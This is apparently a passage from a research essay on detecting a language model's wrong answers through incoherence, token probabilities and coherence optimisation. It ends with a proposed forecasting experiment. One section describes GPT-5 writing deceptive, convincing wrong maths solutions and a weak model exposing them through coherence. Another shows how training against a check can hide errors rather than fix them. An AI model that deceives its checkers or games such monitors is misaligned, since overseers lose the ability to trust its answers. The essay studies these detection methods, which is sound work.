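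The accuracy figures imply that 30 of the 101 errors came from these questions. The signal separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly there, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. If it caught all 30 errors, it caught only 31 of the other 71, or 44%. It scored 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on arithmetic questions.

Token probabilities take even less computation, since they require only one answer. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, used them to teach six small Llama and Qwen models when to decline a factual question. They measured each model's average token probability for its own answers. Then, without using an answer key, they trained the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest averages and to repeat its own answer to the rest.

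Before training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 45% of the questions wrong. After training, it answered only 38% of the questions, and 16% of those answers were wrong. A version trained with an answer key answered about as many questions and got 15% of them wrong. Asaria and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two methods in any of the six models.

They also report that the model answered 36% of all questions wrongly but too confidently for token probabilities to flag the error. This figure must come from a looser threshold than the one in the comparison, where the models declined so many questions that they answered only 2% to 7% of the total wrongly. Still, it shows that token probabilities, like repeated sampling, miss mistakes that a model makes confidently every time.

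Coherence tests could in principle do better here, because a model may always give the same wrong answer to one question but contradict it when answering a related one. To show that this helps in practice, a study would have to give both methods the same number of model calls and count the errors that only the coherence test found. Potash's test of the textile plant needs five calls, as many as Arana and colleagues used for each question.

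### When training rewards coherence

If incoherence is a useful warning of wrong answers, it is also tempting to train models to avoid it. He and colleagues suggest training models to reduce the Martingale Score, and the organisation LawZero has proposed Scientist AI, a system whose training penalises inconsistent probabilities. Such training may make a model more accurate but also stop incoherence from predicting its wrong answers.

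If developers trained the model until all 1,000 answers in the example passed the coherence check, the model might correct 40 of the 100 wrong answers that the check had flagged. The other 60 would become consistent but stay wrong. The 80 right answers that had failed the check would stay right and now pass.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 160 |
| Wrong answers that the check flags | 100 | 0 |
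| Accuracy | 80% | 84% |

The model has improved, but passing the check is no longer evidence that a particular answer is right. Whether this happens in real training depends on how many inconsistent errors training corrects and how many it only hides.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain why it could correct some. They define coherence as how probable a whole set of answers is under a given model:

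$$\chi = \log_2 P(a_1) + \log_2 P(a_2 \mid a_1) + \log_2 P(a_3 \mid a_1, a_2) + \dots$$

This is closer to the mutual support that philosophers discuss than to obeying the rules of probability. In one example, a model has to guess which sauce someone puts on burgers and which on fries. Mayonnaise has a 30% chance for each food, while mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a 35% chance. Choosing the most likely sauce for each food separately gives mustard and ketchup, which have a joint probability of 17.5%. Mayonnaise on both has a joint probability of 30%, because people who like it on one food always like it on the other.

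To find a coherent set of answers, the model answers one question again while the prompt contains its current answers to the others, then repeats this for other questions. If it learned from mostly accurate text, true answers should predict one another better than false ones do, so errors should tend to disappear. Qiu and colleagues prove that their theory can guarantee higher worst-case accuracy when the probabilities of the model that scores the answers are closer to those of the process that generated the true answers. They stress that a better guarantee doesn't prove better results in practice.

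In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-1B answered 100 school maths problems over 40 rounds. On average, its accuracy rose from 25% to 36%. On problems that were not part of the process, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%. No one gave the model the answers, so the improvement must have come from what it had already learned.

The average best round reached 46% and came about halfway through. Some of the difference between 46% and 36% is luck, because picking the best of 40 noisy rounds inflates the score. But Qiu and colleagues also saw some runs collapse in early trials, when each round built only on the previous round's answers. They suspect that the model had settled on answers that were coherent but poor. Drawing half of the answers from the original prompt reduced the problem. They recommend stopping when accuracy or readability starts to decline, but someone without an answer key can't measure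 accuracy.

A conspiracy theory can be coherent and still false. Qiu and colleagues respond that a model's earlier training makes most false but coherent sets of answers improbable, though they leave open whether it rules out all of them. This response fails if the training data contains the falsehood. For example, Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, and coherence optimisation would presumably strengthen that belief.

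Other results from Qiu and colleagues suggest that coherence can reveal errors before anyone trains a model to evade it. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to advanced maths problems and for wrong ones designed to convince. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, far too weak to follow the maths, rated the deceptive solutions as more probable when it read each solution separately. But when it read solutions to about five related problems together, the honest ones raised one another's probability more than the deceptive ones did. GPT-5 wasn't trained or told to defeat this test, so the experiment doesn't establish Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that an adversary could pass it across many related questions only by being truthful.

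As a precaution, developers can keep some coherence checks out of training. Improving a model on one check need not improve it on others, as Paleka and colleagues also found with GPT-4o-mini, so the held-out checks could still expose inconsistencies. They would be useful as warnings only if failing them still predicted wrong answers, which developers would need to measure again after each round of training.

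### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests the most direct version of the idea, which is to add supporting evidence for a claim that nobody can verify and flag that particular answer as unreliable if the model's confidence falls.

Potash comes closest to testing the effect of added evidence, because the conditional questions ask what the model would believe if it learned another fact. But the facts are hypothetical, the worlds are mostly artificial, and every question has a known answer. He et al. study contested opinions, but without outside evidence and only for whole settings. The code experiments add no evidence.

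Forecasting would allow a fair test, since nobody knows the answers when the model makes its forecasts, but researchers can check them later. They could repeat the Anna Reed letter test on questions that will resolve within a few months, adding one new piece of evidence to each, and flag every forecast that moved the wrong way. They would also ask each original question several more times, using the same total number of calls, to see whether disagreement among the repeated answers flagged the errors just as well.

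The test might need many forecasts. If the more probable outcome failed to happen in 56% of flagged forecasts and 12% of the others, as in the screening example, a few dozen forecasts of each kind would show the difference. If the rates were 25% and 20%, researchers would need about 1,100 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Flagged forecasts may be rare, so researchers might have to collect several times as many forecasts in total to find enough flagged ones.

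Even if incoherence clearly predicted errors in election forecasts, it might not predict errors in claims about who wrote an unsigned pamphlet. The forecasts can be checked on a known date, but the authorship may never be settled, so the assumption that the result carries over would remain untested.
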